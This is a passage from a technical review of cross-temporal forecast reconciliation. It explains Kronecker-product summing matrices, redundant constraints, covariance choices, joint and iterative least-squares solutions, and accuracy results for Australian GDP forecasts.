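One is the size of the summing matrix. Covering both dimensions means replacing each entry of the cross-sectional summing matrix with the whole temporal summing matrix multiplied by that entry. For the tourism data, this gives 111 × 28 = 3,108 nodes a year and a matrix of 3,108 rows by 912 columns. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos expected such matrices to become "prohibitively large very quickly". However, the replacement they describe is a Kronecker product, and *Insights into regression-based cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2024) uses that structure to save memory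 and computing time.

The other obstacle is the error covariance matrix, which they thought was harder to handle than its larger size alone would suggest. For the tourism hierarchy it would have about 4.8 million distinct variances and covariances, with only twenty yearly observations to estimate them from. No existing estimator suited both dimensions, since they had ruled out shrinkage over time and structural weights across regions. The averaging method doesn't need this matrix. Its largest covariance matrices are 111 by 111, one for each of the six frequencies, and over time it estimates only variances.

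## 2019 to 2023: One system of equations for both dimensions, and how fast it grows

The joint problem is easiest to see with the forecasts in a table, before they are stacked into one long list. The table below shows made-up figures for one year, using the eight-series hierarchy from the first section, in which a total splits into groups A and B, and these split into five bottom-level series. Each row is a series, and each column is a time node, meaning one period at one frequency.

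| | Year | Half 1 | Half 2 | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 65 | 31 | 34 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| A | 26 | 11 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 39 | 20 | 19 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| AA | 18 | 7 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| AB | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| BA | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| BB | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| BC | 17 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

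The table has 8 × 7 = 56 nodes. Only the 20 in the lower-right block, which covers five series and four quarters, hold free values. The other 36 are sums of those 20.

The cross-sectional rules act on columns. In every column, the Total equals the five bottom-level entries, A equals AA + AB, and B equals BA + BB + BC. The temporal rules act on rows. In every row, the year equals the four quarters and each half equals its two. If $Y$ is the table, $U'$ the cross-sectional constraint matrix (3 by 8) and $Z'$ the temporal one (3 by 7), the two sets of rules are

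$$U'Y = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad Z'Y' = 0 .$$

The rules for adding up series are the same in a quarter as in a year, and the rules for adding up time periods are the same for the Total as for BC. The rest of this section follows from this, which holds only if every series exists at every frequency. If a tourism board counted some regions once a year and the rest monthly, the table would have missing entries and the shortcuts below would fail.

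One can also build the whole table from its free block. Call that block $D$, for the detailed values. Multiplying it on the left by the cross-sectional summing matrix $S$ adds up the series, which gives all eight rows for the four quarters. Multiplying the result on the right by the transposed temporal summing matrix $R'$ adds up the quarters. So, as Girolimetto and Di Fonzo write it,

$$Y = S\,D\,R' .$$

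The order of the two multiplications does not change the result. Adding the series first gives a Total for the year of 15 + 16 + 16 + 18 = 65, and adding the quarters first gives 18 + 8 + 16 + 6 + 17 = 65.

### From a table to a single list

Least-squares reconciliation uses an error covariance matrix with a row and a column for every node, so the table's 56 nodes first have to be put into one list. The two small summing matrices also have to be combined into one large one.

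Take the node for series $i$ in period $j$. Written out, the product $SDR'$ is

$$y_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{q} S_{ia}\,R_{jq}\,d_{aq},$$

where $a$ runs over the five bottom-level series and $q$ over the four quarters. The coefficient on each detailed value is the product of one entry of $S$ and one entry of $R$. It equals 1 if series $i$ contains series $a$ and period $j$ contains quarter $q$, and 0 otherwise. For example, B in the second half contains three series and two quarters, so it is the sum of six detailed values: 2 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 19.

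Now read the table row by row, listing all seven periods of the Total, then all seven of A, and so on. The large summing matrix then consists of copies of $R$ laid out in the pattern of $S$:

$$S\otimes R = \begin{pmatrix} R&R&R&R&R\\ R&R&0&0&0\\ 0&0&R&R&R\\ R&0&0&0&0\\ 0&R&0&0&0\\ 0&0&R&0&0\\ 0&0&0&R&0\\ 0&0&0&0&R \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the Kronecker product of $S$ and $R$, written $S\otimes R$. Each $R$ and each 0 is a block of 7 rows and 4 columns, so the matrix has 56 rows and 20 columns. If $y$ is the full list and $d$ lists the detailed values in the same row-by-row order, then $y = (S\otimes R)\,d$.

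Reading the table column by column instead puts all eight series for the year first, then all eight for the first half, and so on. The summing matrix for that order is $R\otimes S$, with copies of $S$ laid out in the pattern of $R$. The two matrices contain the same entries in a different order.

It is easy to mix up the two orders without noticing, because both matrices are 56 by 20 and either can be multiplied by either list without an error. If a forecaster applies $S\otimes R$ to detailed values listed quarter by quarter, the row for A's annual figure adds the first eight numbers in the list. In the correct order, these are the four quarters of AA and the four of AB, which sum to 26. In the wrong order, they are all five series in the first quarter and three of them in the second, which sum to 24.

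The covariance matrix must follow the same order as the list. If the table is read row by row, each block on the matrix's diagonal holds the covariances between different periods of one series, and if it is read column by column, each block holds the covariances between different series in one period. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto convert between the two versions of the matrix with a permutation matrix, which only reorders rows and columns. They mostly read the table row by row because this keeps the aggregate series together at the top of the list and the bottom-level series at the end, whereas reading column by column makes the two kinds alternate from one period to the next.

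### How the summing matrix became a single product

Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos had described this replacement in words in 2019, as a reason not to attempt a joint solution. A year later Di Fonzo and Girolimetto solved the joint problem, but they still advised against building the summing matrix for large collections of series, because handling sums in two dimensions at once "may be tedious and prone to errors".

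The trouble came partly from the order they chose. In a single dimension, the usual layout puts the aggregates above the bottom level, so the lower part of the summing matrix is an identity matrix. They kept that layout for the joint problem, putting the 36 sums of the small example above the 20 detailed values. In this order the summing matrix is no longer a Kronecker product, and a further permutation matrix is needed to put the results back into the order of the table.

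For bottom-up forecasts they recommended staying with the table. If $C$ is the part of $S$ that produces aggregate series and $K$ the part of $R$ that produces longer periods, the coherent table has four blocks:

$$Y = \begin{pmatrix} C D K' & C D\\ D K' & D\end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower right block holds the quarterly forecasts of the bottom-level series, and the other blocks are sums of these forecasts across series, quarters, or both.

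By September 2022 Di Fonzo and Girolimetto were writing the matrix as the single product $S\otimes R$. *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (Girolimetto, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2023) uses the same product. In 2019 Athanasopoulos had expected the matrix to grow too large.

Forecasters who use current software do not build the full matrix themselves. *Forecast Reconciliation in R* (Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026) describes the FoReco package. The user supplies a table of base forecasts, with series as rows and periods as columns, the cross-sectional matrix, and the list of block lengths, which is 4, 2 and 1 for quarterly data. The package returns a reconciled table of the same shape.

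The product form also covers rules other than plain sums. For example, a company's annual headcount is either the average or the last value of its monthly headcounts. The rows of $R$ for longer periods then contain fractions or a single 1 at the end, and the Kronecker product works as before because each rule is still linear.

### Rules that repeat each other

The constraint form of reconciliation needs a list of equations that must equal zero. In the small example, three cross-sectional rules in each of seven columns make 21 equations, and three temporal rules in each of eight rows make 24. With the table read row by row, the stacked system is

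$$\begin{pmatrix} U'\otimes I_7\\ I_8\otimes Z' \end{pmatrix} y = 0 ,$$

with 45 equations in 56 unknowns. But 20 of the 56 values are free, so only 56 − 20 = 36 of the equations can be independent. The other nine must follow from the rest.

The redundant rules are the cross-sectional rules for the longer periods. Suppose that the Total equals its five parts in every quarter, and that every series adds up over the year. Then the annual Total and the sum of the five annual parts both equal the sum of the same 20 quarterly values, so a rule that sets them equal adds nothing new. The same argument applies to each of the three aggregate series in each of the three longer periods, which makes nine redundant rules.

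There is also a short algebraic proof, and it covers base forecasts, which break the rules. $U'Y$ is the table of 21 gaps across series and $YZ$ the table of 24 gaps over time. For any table whatever,

$$(U'Y)\,Z = U'\,(YZ) .$$

Each side is a 3-by-3 table, so there are nine exact relations among the 45 gaps. The country with regions X and Y from the previous section is the smallest case, with three series, three periods and one relation. Its base forecasts for the year and its two halves were 107, 51 and 50 for the Total, 60, 28 and 29 for X, and 41, 20 and 18 for Y. The gaps between the Total and its regions are 6 for the year and 3 for each half, and 6 − 3 − 3 = 0. The gaps between the year and its halves are 6 for the Total and 3 for each region, which also gives 6 − 3 − 3 = 0. If the annual forecast for the country were 108, both calculations would give 1. The two results are always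 equal, so any five of the six gaps determine the sixth.

Redundancy is a practical problem because the constraint formula inverts the covariance matrix of the gaps, which has no inverse when one gap is an exact combination of others. Deleting redundant equations until none remain solves this. Any of them can be deleted as long as the remaining equations imply the deleted ones, because the set of coherent tables then stays the same. In an example with one total, two components and quarterly data, which has 16 equations and 13 independent ones, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto point out that one may delete the first three rows, the last three, or rows 5, 10 and 15.

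Finding removable rows by inspection is harder in a large hierarchy, so they give a general method, which keeps the temporal rules for every series and the cross-sectional rules only at the highest frequency. In the eight-series example this leaves 24 + 12 = 36 equations. Keeping the cross-sectional rules in every column and the temporal rules only for the bottom-level series also leaves 36 (21 + 15). Di Fonzo had encountered the same redundancy in work on economic statistics published in 1990, which estimated several series at once given their sum in each period and their totals over time.

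The summing form avoids the problem, because its 20 unknowns are free to begin with.

### How the counts multiply

Let $n$ be the number of series, of which $n_a$ are aggregates and $n_b$ are at the bottom level. In each year, let $m$ be the number of periods at the highest frequency and $k^*$ the number of longer periods. The table below gives the general formulas and four cases: the small example; the 95 quarterly series of Australian GDP, broken down by income and by expenditure; the 111 monthly series of visitor nights that Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos used; and a version of the tourism data that also splits each region by purpose of travel.

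| | Formula | Small example | GDP, 95 series | Tourism, 111 series | Tourism, 525 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time nodes a year | $k^*+m$ | 7 | 7 | 28 | 28 |
| All nodes | $n(k^*+m)$ | 56 | 665 | 3,108 | 14,700 |
| Bottom-level values | $n_b m$ | 20 | 248 | 912 | 3,648 |
| Stacked equations | $n_a(k^*+m)+nk^*$ | 45 | 516 | 2,756 | 14,588 |
| Redundant equations | $n_a k^*$ | 9 | 99 | 560 | 3,536 |
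| Independent equations | $n_a m+nk^*$ | 36 | 417 | 2,196 | 11,052 |
| Distinct variances and covariances | $N(N+1)/2$, with $N$ nodes | 1,596 | 221,445 | 4,831,386 | 108,052,350 |

If the forecaster uses every block length that divides the longest period evenly, the number of time nodes is the sum of the divisors of $m$. This gives the 7 and the 28 in the table, and 60 for hourly data with the day as the longest period. Each new region in a monthly hierarchy therefore adds 28 nodes. A later section covers leaving some levels out.

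This growth is mild by itself. The 3,108 nodes are about 3.4 times the 912 bottom-level values, and reconciling the tourism data first in one dimension and then in the other already involves all 3,108. Joint reconciliation, however, must handle them all in one calculation. For a year's forecasts, cross-sectional reconciliation means 28 separate problems with 35 equations each, and temporal reconciliation means 111 problems with 16 equations each. The joint problem is a single system of 2,196 equations.

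The matrices grow much faster than the number of nodes. The cross-sectional summing matrix for tourism has 111 × 76 = 8,436 entries, the temporal one has 28 × 12 = 336, and their Kronecker product has 8,436 × 336, or about 2.8 million.

Some of this size comes from duplicate series. When a state has only one zone, or a zone only one region, the same series appears at two levels of the hierarchy. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto count only 105 distinct series among the 111, and the larger tourism dataset shrinks from 555 to the 525 in the table. Removing the six duplicates from the smaller dataset lowers the number of covariance entries from 4.8 million to 4.3 million. Duplicates can also leave the covariance matrix without an inverse, because two copies of one series have identical forecast errors and so produce two identical rows.

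### Storing, solving and estimating

A joint solution has three costs: storing the rules, solving the equations and estimating the error covariance matrix. They behave very differently.

Storing the rules is the least demanding part. At eight bytes per entry, the full tourism summing matrix takes about 23 megabytes, which was not much even in 2019, and the 525-series version takes about 430 megabytes. Nearly all the entries are zeros. Each month of each region counts towards four geographical levels at six frequencies, so the tourism matrix has 912 × 24 = 21,888 ones, or 0.8% of its entries. A sparse matrix format records only the nonzero entries and their positions. The constraint matrix has an even smaller share of nonzero entries, about 11,600 out of 6.8 million. A program can avoid storing either matrix by keeping the two small summing matrices and multiplying by one after the other,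 as in $SDR'$.

The arithmetic needed to solve a dense system grows with the cube of its size, so doubling both the number of series and the number of time nodes multiplies the equations by about four and the arithmetic by about 64. By this measure, the joint system for tourism takes about six thousand times as much arithmetic as all the one-dimensional problems together. That is a few billion operations, which a laptop completes in about a second. The 525-series version takes about 127 times as much again and needs roughly a gigabyte of memory for the system alone, so it is slow but feasible. A forecaster who re-estimates the weights at each of 61 forecast origins, as in the tourism experiment, has to solve the system 61 times.

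How much computation sparse matrices save depends on the covariance matrix. If it is diagonal, inverting it only requires the reciprocal of each variance, and the summing form leaves only a 912-by-912 system for the tourism data. The system in the constraint form stays sparse, because the matrix entry for two equations is nonzero only if they share a node. With a full covariance matrix, multiplying by the rules still takes little computation, but the system itself becomes dense. The constraint form is then preferable because it never inverts the covariance matrix. Girolimetto and colleagues also describe it as the more general and more efficient form.

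In 2020 Di Fonzo and Girolimetto suggested that the problem's fast growth was probably why earlier researchers had settled for approximate procedures. They argued, however, that standard linear algebra and better computers had already made the exact least-squares solution feasible.

Neither helps with estimating the covariance matrix. Each year of data gives one observation of the joint hierarchy, a vector of the errors at all 3,108 nodes. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos had 14 years of training data at their first forecast origin, which gives 14 vectors containing 43,512 numbers in total. Estimating the full matrix would mean estimating 4.8 million variances and covariances from them, about 111 for each number.

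A sample covariance matrix built from 14 vectors has a rank of at most 14, so at least 3,094 independent combinations of nodes have an estimated error variance of exactly zero. Neither form of the reconciliation formula can use it, because each would have to invert a matrix that has no inverse. The tourism board would need more than three thousand years of data to have as many observations as nodes.

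This problem is much smaller in cross-sectional reconciliation, because every month supplies a new observation of all 111 series, so 14 years supply 168. In the joint problem, monthly data make each vector longer without adding any vectors, because the number of vectors depends on the length of the longest period in the hierarchy. With hourly data and the day as the longest period, each series has 60 time nodes instead of 28, but a single year supplies 365 vectors.

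Sparse storage does not solve this problem, because setting an entry of the covariance matrix to zero means assuming that two forecast errors are uncorrelated, which may be false. The zeros in the summing matrix come from the hierarchy itself, for example from the fact that Sydney is not part of Queensland. The forecasts for Sydney in January and for the whole country over the year come from models fitted to overlapping data, so their errors will usually be correlated. With 14 observations, a forecaster has to make assumptions about most of the covariance matrix, and those assumptions affect how much reconciliation changes each of the 3,108 forecasts.

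## 2020: Solving the joint problem by least squares

Di Fonzo and Girolimetto posted their joint solution as a preprint in 2020, and the *International Journal of Forecasting* published it in 2023. They derived a closed-form solution to the joint problem for any given error covariance matrix. A few decades of data are not enough to estimate the full matrix, so they proposed several simplified versions of it. They also proposed a procedure that avoids solving the large joint system by alternating between reconciling across series and across time. They compared these methods on the Australian national accounts.

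### The problem and its solution

Put the base forecasts in one list $\hat y$, reading the table of series and periods row by row. Let $H'$ be the constraint matrix without its redundant rules, which has 417 rows and 665 columns for the 95 GDP series. The model treats each base forecast as a coherent target value plus an error. The errors have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Omega$. The reconciled forecasts are the values of $y$ that solve

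$$\min_y\;(y-\hat y)'\,\Omega^{-1}(y-\hat y)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad H'y=0 .$$

If $\Omega$ is diagonal, the expression is a sum of squared adjustments, each divided by the error variance of its node. Moving a forecast with an error variance of 4 by two units then adds as much to the sum as moving one with a variance of 1 by one unit.

To solve the problem, attach a Lagrange multiplier to each rule and collect the multipliers in a vector $\lambda$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $y=\hat y-\Omega H\lambda$. Since $y$ must satisfy $H'y=0$, it follows that $H'\Omega H\lambda=H'\hat y$. Solving for $\lambda$ and substituting gives

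$$\tilde y=\hat y-\Omega H\,(H'\Omega H)^{-1}H'\hat y .$$

This is the constraint formula from the first section, except that $H$ now contains the rules for both dimensions. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto also write it in terms of the coherence errors $d=-H'\hat y$, the amounts by which the base forecasts miss each rule:

$$\tilde y=\hat y+\Omega H\,(H'\Omega H)^{-1}d .$$

Reconciliation therefore adds to each base forecast a weighted combination of the coherence errors, with weights determined by the matrix $\Omega$. A forecast with a large error variance receives a larger share of the correction. A forecast can also change because its errors are correlated with those of other forecasts in a violated constraint.

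The country with regions X and Y from the earlier example has nine nodes and five independent rules. When $\Omega$ is the identity matrix, the multipliers are 4 for the Total's rule over time, −1 for each region's rule over time, and 3 for each half's rule across regions.

We subtract each rule's multiplier from its aggregate and add it to each of its parts. The annual Total is the aggregate in one rule, so it falls by 4 to 103. The first-half Total is a part in the rule over time and the aggregate in the rule across regions, so it becomes 51 + 4 − 3 = 52. Region X in the first half is a part in both of its rules, so it becomes 28 − 1 + 3 = 30. The table lists the forecasts for the year, the first half and the second half, in that order.

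| | Total | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 107, 51, 50 | 60, 28, 29 | 41, 20, 18 |
| Joint, identity matrix | 103, 52, 51 | 61, 30, 31 | 42, 22, 20 |
| Joint, structural weights | 101, 51, 50 | 60, 29.5, 30.5 | 41, 21.5, 19.5 |

The annual forecast for X rises from 60 to 61, although the original half-year forecasts sum to only 57. Temporal reconciliation alone would have lowered it to 59, but the national forecasts imply that the regional ones are too low, and the joint solution uses both sets of rules at once.

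With structural weights, the annual Total has a variance of 4 and each regional half-year has a variance of 1, so the annual Total takes a larger correction and falls to 101. The reconciled forecasts happen to match those from the averaging method. Their squared adjustments sum to 45, while the identity solution's sum to 36, the minimum for any coherent set of forecasts.

As in a single dimension, reconciliation is guaranteed not to increase any node's error variance only if it uses the true covariance matrix. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) adds that treating an estimated matrix as the true one makes the reconciled prediction intervals systematically too narrow, and proposes a Bayesian method that accounts for the uncertainty in the estimate.

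### What to assume about the errors

Like the tourism data, the GDP data have too few yearly observations, with only ten years of data for 665 nodes at the first forecast origin. The table lists the main alternatives, with the counts for the 95 quarterly series.

| Choice of $\Omega$ | Correlations it ignores | Variances and covariances to estimate | Years needed for an invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
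| Identity | All | 0 | None |
| Structural | All | 0 | None |
| Hierarchy variance | All | 665 | Very few |
| Series variance | All | 285 | Very few |
| Block-diagonal | Between periods and between frequencies | 13,680 | More than 95, or far fewer with shrinkage |
| Autocovariance | Between series and between frequencies | 1,330 | More than 4 |
| Full sample matrix | None | 221,445 | More than 665 |
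| Full matrix with shrinkage | None, but pulls all of them towards zero | 221,445 | Far fewer than 665 |

The identity matrix gives annual GDP the same error variance as one quarter of a minor spending item. Structural weights instead use the number of bottom-level nodes that each node contains, which is now the number of bottom-level series times the number of highest-frequency periods it covers. In the eight-series quarterly hierarchy, the annual Total contains 5 × 4 = 20 bottom-level nodes, and the first-quarter forecast for B contains 3 × 1 = 3.

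Hierarchy variance scaling estimates a separate variance for every node, such as the first quarter of a series or the second, so with ten years of data each estimate uses ten residuals. Series variance scaling estimates one variance for each series at each frequency, so the quarterly variance uses all 40 quarterly residuals. Both use one-step-ahead residuals, although the quarterly forecasts run up to four quarters ahead and errors usually grow with the horizon. They therefore tend to overstate the reliability of the fourth-quarter forecast.

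The block-diagonal matrix keeps the correlations between series in the same period. It uses one 95-by-95 covariance matrix for each frequency, repeated for every period at that frequency. This assumes that overshooting in one quarter makes a model no more likely to overshoot in the next, and that annual errors are unrelated to quarterly ones. The quarterly matrix gets four observations a year and the annual matrix only one, so the requirement of more than 95 years of data comes from the annual matrix. Shrinking each matrix towards its diagonal removes that requirement.

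Autocovariance scaling, which Nystrup and colleagues had introduced for temporal hierarchies, makes the opposite assumption. It keeps the correlations between the periods of one series at one frequency, such as the four quarters of a year, and treats different series as unrelated. It needs more than four years of residuals for quarterly data and more than twelve years for monthly data.

Di Fonzo and Girolimetto considered both patterns unrealistic and called the assumption of unrelated series "very simple (maybe too simple!)". They presented the two as opposite extremes and as first practical ways to make a joint solution feasible.

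Shrinking the full matrix keeps every kind of correlation, including those between an annual forecast for one series and a quarterly forecast for another. But ten observations provide very little information about 221,445 numbers, so the shrinkage weight will usually be close to one, making the result similar to hierarchy variance scaling.

They also agreed with the objection by Jeon, Panagiotelis and Petropoulos that such weights depend on how well the models fit the past, not on the accuracy measure the forecaster will use later. To address this, they suggested choosing the weights by cross-validation or, with enough data, by machine learning.

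Work on the covariance matrix has continued since then. According to Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026), the FoReco software offers more than a dozen residual-based covariance estimators for cross-temporal reconciliation. For hierarchies across series, *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) still calls estimating this matrix the central task in finite samples. Its estimator shrinks towards a matrix based on a few common factors that drive the errors of all series. The usual shrinkage target sets every correlation to zero, which is implausible when one recession can cause errors in all the forecasts.

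### Alternating until both sets of rules hold

The iterative procedure never forms the large system. It repeats the first two steps of the averaging method and drops the averaging:

1. Reconcile each series over time, starting from the base forecasts.
2. Reconcile the result across series, separately in each period, using the weights for that period's frequency.
3. Add up the absolute gaps that remain between the longer periods and their parts, over all series. Stop if the sum is below a small tolerance, such as one millionth. Otherwise return to step 1 with the current forecasts.

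Only the gaps over time need checking, because step 2 has closed the gaps across series. The next table continues the example in which the plain sequence failed, with the same weights. The last two columns give the sum of the absolute gaps in each dimension.

| Stage | Total | X | Y | Gaps across series | Gaps over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 107, 51, 50 | 60, 28, 29 | 41, 20, 18 | 12 | 12 |
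| Round 1, over time | 105, 53, 52 | 59, 29, 30 | 40, 21, 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Round 1, across series | 99, 52, 51 | 59, 30, 31 | 40, 22, 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Round 2, over time | 100.3, 50.7, 49.7 | 59.7, 29.3, 30.3 | 40.7, 21.3, 19.3 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers in this example are simple enough that the gaps vanish in the second round. For the 95 GDP series at the first forecast origin, with a tolerance of one millionth, the procedure took 15 rounds starting with the temporal step and 14 starting with the cross-sectional step. In both cases, the remaining gaps were negligible from the fourth round onwards. Each round consists of 95 temporal problems with three equations each and seven cross-sectional problems with 33 equations each, while the joint solution requires one system of 417 equations.

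Di Fonzo and Girolimetto compare the procedure to iterative proportional fitting, which Deming and Stephan published in 1940 and which economists know as the RAS method. That method starts from a table whose inner cells should add up to known row and column totals. It scales every row to its total, then every column, which disturbs the rows again, and repeats until both match. Iterative reconciliation also alternates between rows and columns, but it uses least-squares adjustments instead of proportional scaling. Its totals are also forecasts, so they can change along with their parts.

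Iteration also makes the forecasts depend less on the order of reconciliation. With averaging, changing the order had shifted the GDP forecasts by −0.3% to +0.4%. For the 79 series that are always positive, the two orders differed less with iteration than with averaging at all three frequencies. In the small example, iteration gives an annual Total of 100.3 in either order.

With real data, the results still depend somewhat on the order, and they had no rule for choosing it in advance. They kept the order that Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos had used, reconciling across time first.

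The procedure also works for quantities that cannot be negative, which were an obstacle for the averaging method. Each step passes only forecasts to the next, so a forecaster can use a solver that rules out negative values for either step.

The drawback is that each step minimises its own criterion with its own weights. The final forecasts are coherent but, unlike the joint solution, need not minimise any single criterion. The next section covers Di Fonzo and Girolimetto's 2022 proof of the conditions under which iteration reaches the joint solution.

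### One GDP, two breakdowns

The test data describe Australian GDP at current prices. Statisticians measure GDP once as income, such as wages and profits, and once as expenditure, such as consumption and investment. The income side has ten detailed items and five subtotals, and the expenditure side has 53 detailed items and 26 subtotals. With GDP itself, this makes 95 series.

Two breakdowns of the same total do not form a single tree. Tourism data can be grouped by state or by purpose of travel, and both groupings add up the same detailed figures. In the national accounts, the detailed income and expenditure items are different quantities, and only GDP appears in both. These series therefore obey general linear constraints, a set of equations that need not come from adding up one set of bottom-level series.

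Bisaglia, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020), in *Fully reconciled GDP forecasts from Income and Expenditure sides*, wrote these constraints as a matrix with 33 rows and 95 columns. One row sets GDP equal to the sum of its ten income items, and another sets it equal to the sum of its 53 expenditure items. The other 31 rows define the subtotals. This leaves 95 − 33 = 62 free values, one fewer than the 63 detailed items, because the two sides must add up to the same GDP.

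Earlier work by Athanasopoulos and colleagues had reconciled the income and expenditure sides separately. Each side was coherent, but the two GDP forecasts generally differed, which could "confuse and annoy the user". Bisaglia and colleagues, who made that criticism, put all the rules into one problem and obtained a single GDP forecast. It improved on the base forecast by more than the separate expenditure-side forecast did at every horizon from one to four quarters. It also improved by more than the income-side forecast did at three and four quarters, and by about the same amount at one and two.

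The constraint form of reconciliation handles this without change. Structural weights are harder to apply because they are row sums of the summing matrix. If the forecaster writes one expenditure item as the ten income items minus the other 52 expenditure items, its row sums to 10 − 52 = −42, which cannot be a variance.

The euro area accounts in *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* (2023) have a third breakdown, by output, and cover 19 countries. Five of the countries also report a statistical discrepancy on at least one side. This item makes up the difference between the separate estimates, and the rules must include it too.

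### Accuracy on the Australian accounts

The data run from the last quarter of 1984 to the first quarter of 2018. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto trained the first models on 40 quarters, forecast one year ahead, added one quarter to the training data and repeated the process, which gave 91 forecast origins. At each origin, they selected an ARIMA model automatically for every series at every frequency. Each series therefore had seven base forecasts, for four quarters, two half-years and one year.

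They compared thirteen reconciliation methods. The table gives the relative MSE over all 95 series for the best methods of each type and for the other two joint solutions. The last column averages over all seven forecasts. The averaging and iterative methods use shrinkage across series, with their temporal weights in brackets.

| Method | Quarterly | Half-yearly | Annual | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
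| Base forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cross-sectional only (shrinkage) | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.969 |
| Temporal only (autocovariance) | 0.989 | 0.879 | 0.769 | 0.923 |
| Averaging (series variance) | 0.965 | 0.862 | 0.752 | 0.901 |
| Averaging (autocovariance) | 0.959 | 0.853 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Iterative (autocovariance) | 0.959 | 0.852 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Joint (autocovariance) | 0.967 | 0.858 | 0.753 | 0.902 |
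| Joint (series variance) | 0.967 | 0.865 | 0.756 | 0.904 |
| Joint (block-diagonal, shrinkage) | 0.973 | 0.871 | 0.757 | 0.910 |

On average, all the cross-temporal methods beat both single-dimension methods, and they beat temporal reconciliation alone by 1.4% to 3.0%. Most of the improvement comes from the longer periods. The annual models had between 10 and 32 observations, so temporal reconciliation alone cut the annual error by 23%. For quarterly forecasts, the best method gained about 4%.

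The overall figure of 0.895 is a geometric mean of seven ratios, so it also depends on how many forecasts there are at each frequency. On a logarithmic scale, the two half-yearly forecasts account for about 41% of the gain. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto remark that analysts and decision makers probably have little use for these forecasts, which are included mainly to improve the others.

Accuracy improved more for the 32 aggregate series than for the 63 detailed ones. For the aggregates, the iterative method with autocovariance weights had a relative MSE of 0.868, compared with 0.926 for cross-sectional and 0.933 for temporal reconciliation alone. For the detailed series, its relative MSE was 0.909, only slightly better than the 0.917 of temporal reconciliation alone.

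The joint solution is optimal when the covariance matrix is right, but it did not give the most accurate forecasts, most likely because none of the matrices used was close to the true one. The joint method with autocovariance weights ignores all correlations between series, and the block-diagonal version ignores all correlations over time. The iterative method is not guaranteed to be optimal, but it uses autocorrelation in its temporal step and correlations between series in its cross-sectional step.

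The differences are small in any case. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto ranked the fourteen sets of forecasts for each series, with a lower rank being better, and applied the Friedman and Nemenyi tests. Two average ranks had to differ by more than 2.04 to be significantly different at the 5% level.

| Method | Average rank, all forecasts | Average rank, one quarter ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative (three versions) | 5.19 to 5.44 | 5.92 to 5.94 |
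| Averaging (three versions) | 5.98 to 6.04 | 6.51 to 6.79 |
| Joint, autocovariance | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Joint, series variance | 6.78 | 7.40 |
| Joint, block-diagonal | 7.54 | 9.06 |
| Temporal only (three versions) | 8.23 to 8.40 | 9.36 to 9.92 |
| Cross-sectional only | 12.27 | 5.98 |
| Base forecasts | 13.09 | 8.81 |

Over all forecasts, the best iterative version was significantly better than the base forecasts, every single-dimension method and the joint block-diagonal solution. It was not significantly better than the averaging methods or the other two joint solutions. As in the tourism experiment, the tests probably overstate the certainty, because the series are not independent.

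For forecasts one quarter ahead, however, cross-sectional reconciliation alone did about as well as the best iterative version. Temporal reconciliation alone and the joint block-diagonal solution ranked behind the base forecasts.

### Where reconciliation made forecasts worse

Reconciliation rarely raised the average error for a group of series, and then only slightly. For the 63 detailed series, cross-sectional reconciliation raised the error of forecasts four quarters ahead by 0.9%, and the joint block-diagonal solution raised the error one quarter ahead by 0.4%. For the 32 aggregates, temporal reconciliation with autocovariance weights raised the error two quarters ahead by 1.5%. The averaging and iterative methods never had a relative MSE above 1 for any of these groups at any horizon.

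Individual series fared worse, and GDP is one of them. The table gives the relative MSE for GDP itself.

| Method | One quarter ahead | Annual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-sectional only (shrinkage) | 0.974 | 0.712 | 0.872 |
| Temporal only (autocovariance) | 1.088 | 0.605 | 0.875 |
| Averaging (series variance) | 1.125 | 0.549 | 0.816 |
| Iterative (autocovariance) | 1.050 | 0.543 | 0.804 |
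| Joint (autocovariance) | 1.070 | 0.540 | 0.804 |

The cross-temporal methods in the table cut the error of the annual GDP forecast by about 45% but increased the error of the one-quarter-ahead forecast by 5% to 12%. Making forecasts add up over time ties the quarterly forecasts to an annual forecast from a model with few observations, which may explain the larger quarterly error. A forecaster who cares only about GDP in the next quarter would have done better with cross-sectional reconciliation alone.

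The pattern was stronger for compensation of employees, the wage item in the income accounts. The same three cross-temporal methods made its quarterly forecasts worse at every horizon, by 0.6% to 8.9%, but cut its annual error by about 41%. Cross-sectional reconciliation alone made the forecasts for this series 1.9% worse over all frequencies.

Forecasts of changes in inventories, which swing between positive and negative values, were also mostly worse one and two quarters ahead. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto attribute this to the base forecasts, which were much poorer for this series than for the others. Girolimetto and colleagues later reconciled whole probability distributions for the same 95 series.

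## 2022 to 2025: When sequential, iterative and joint reconciliation agree

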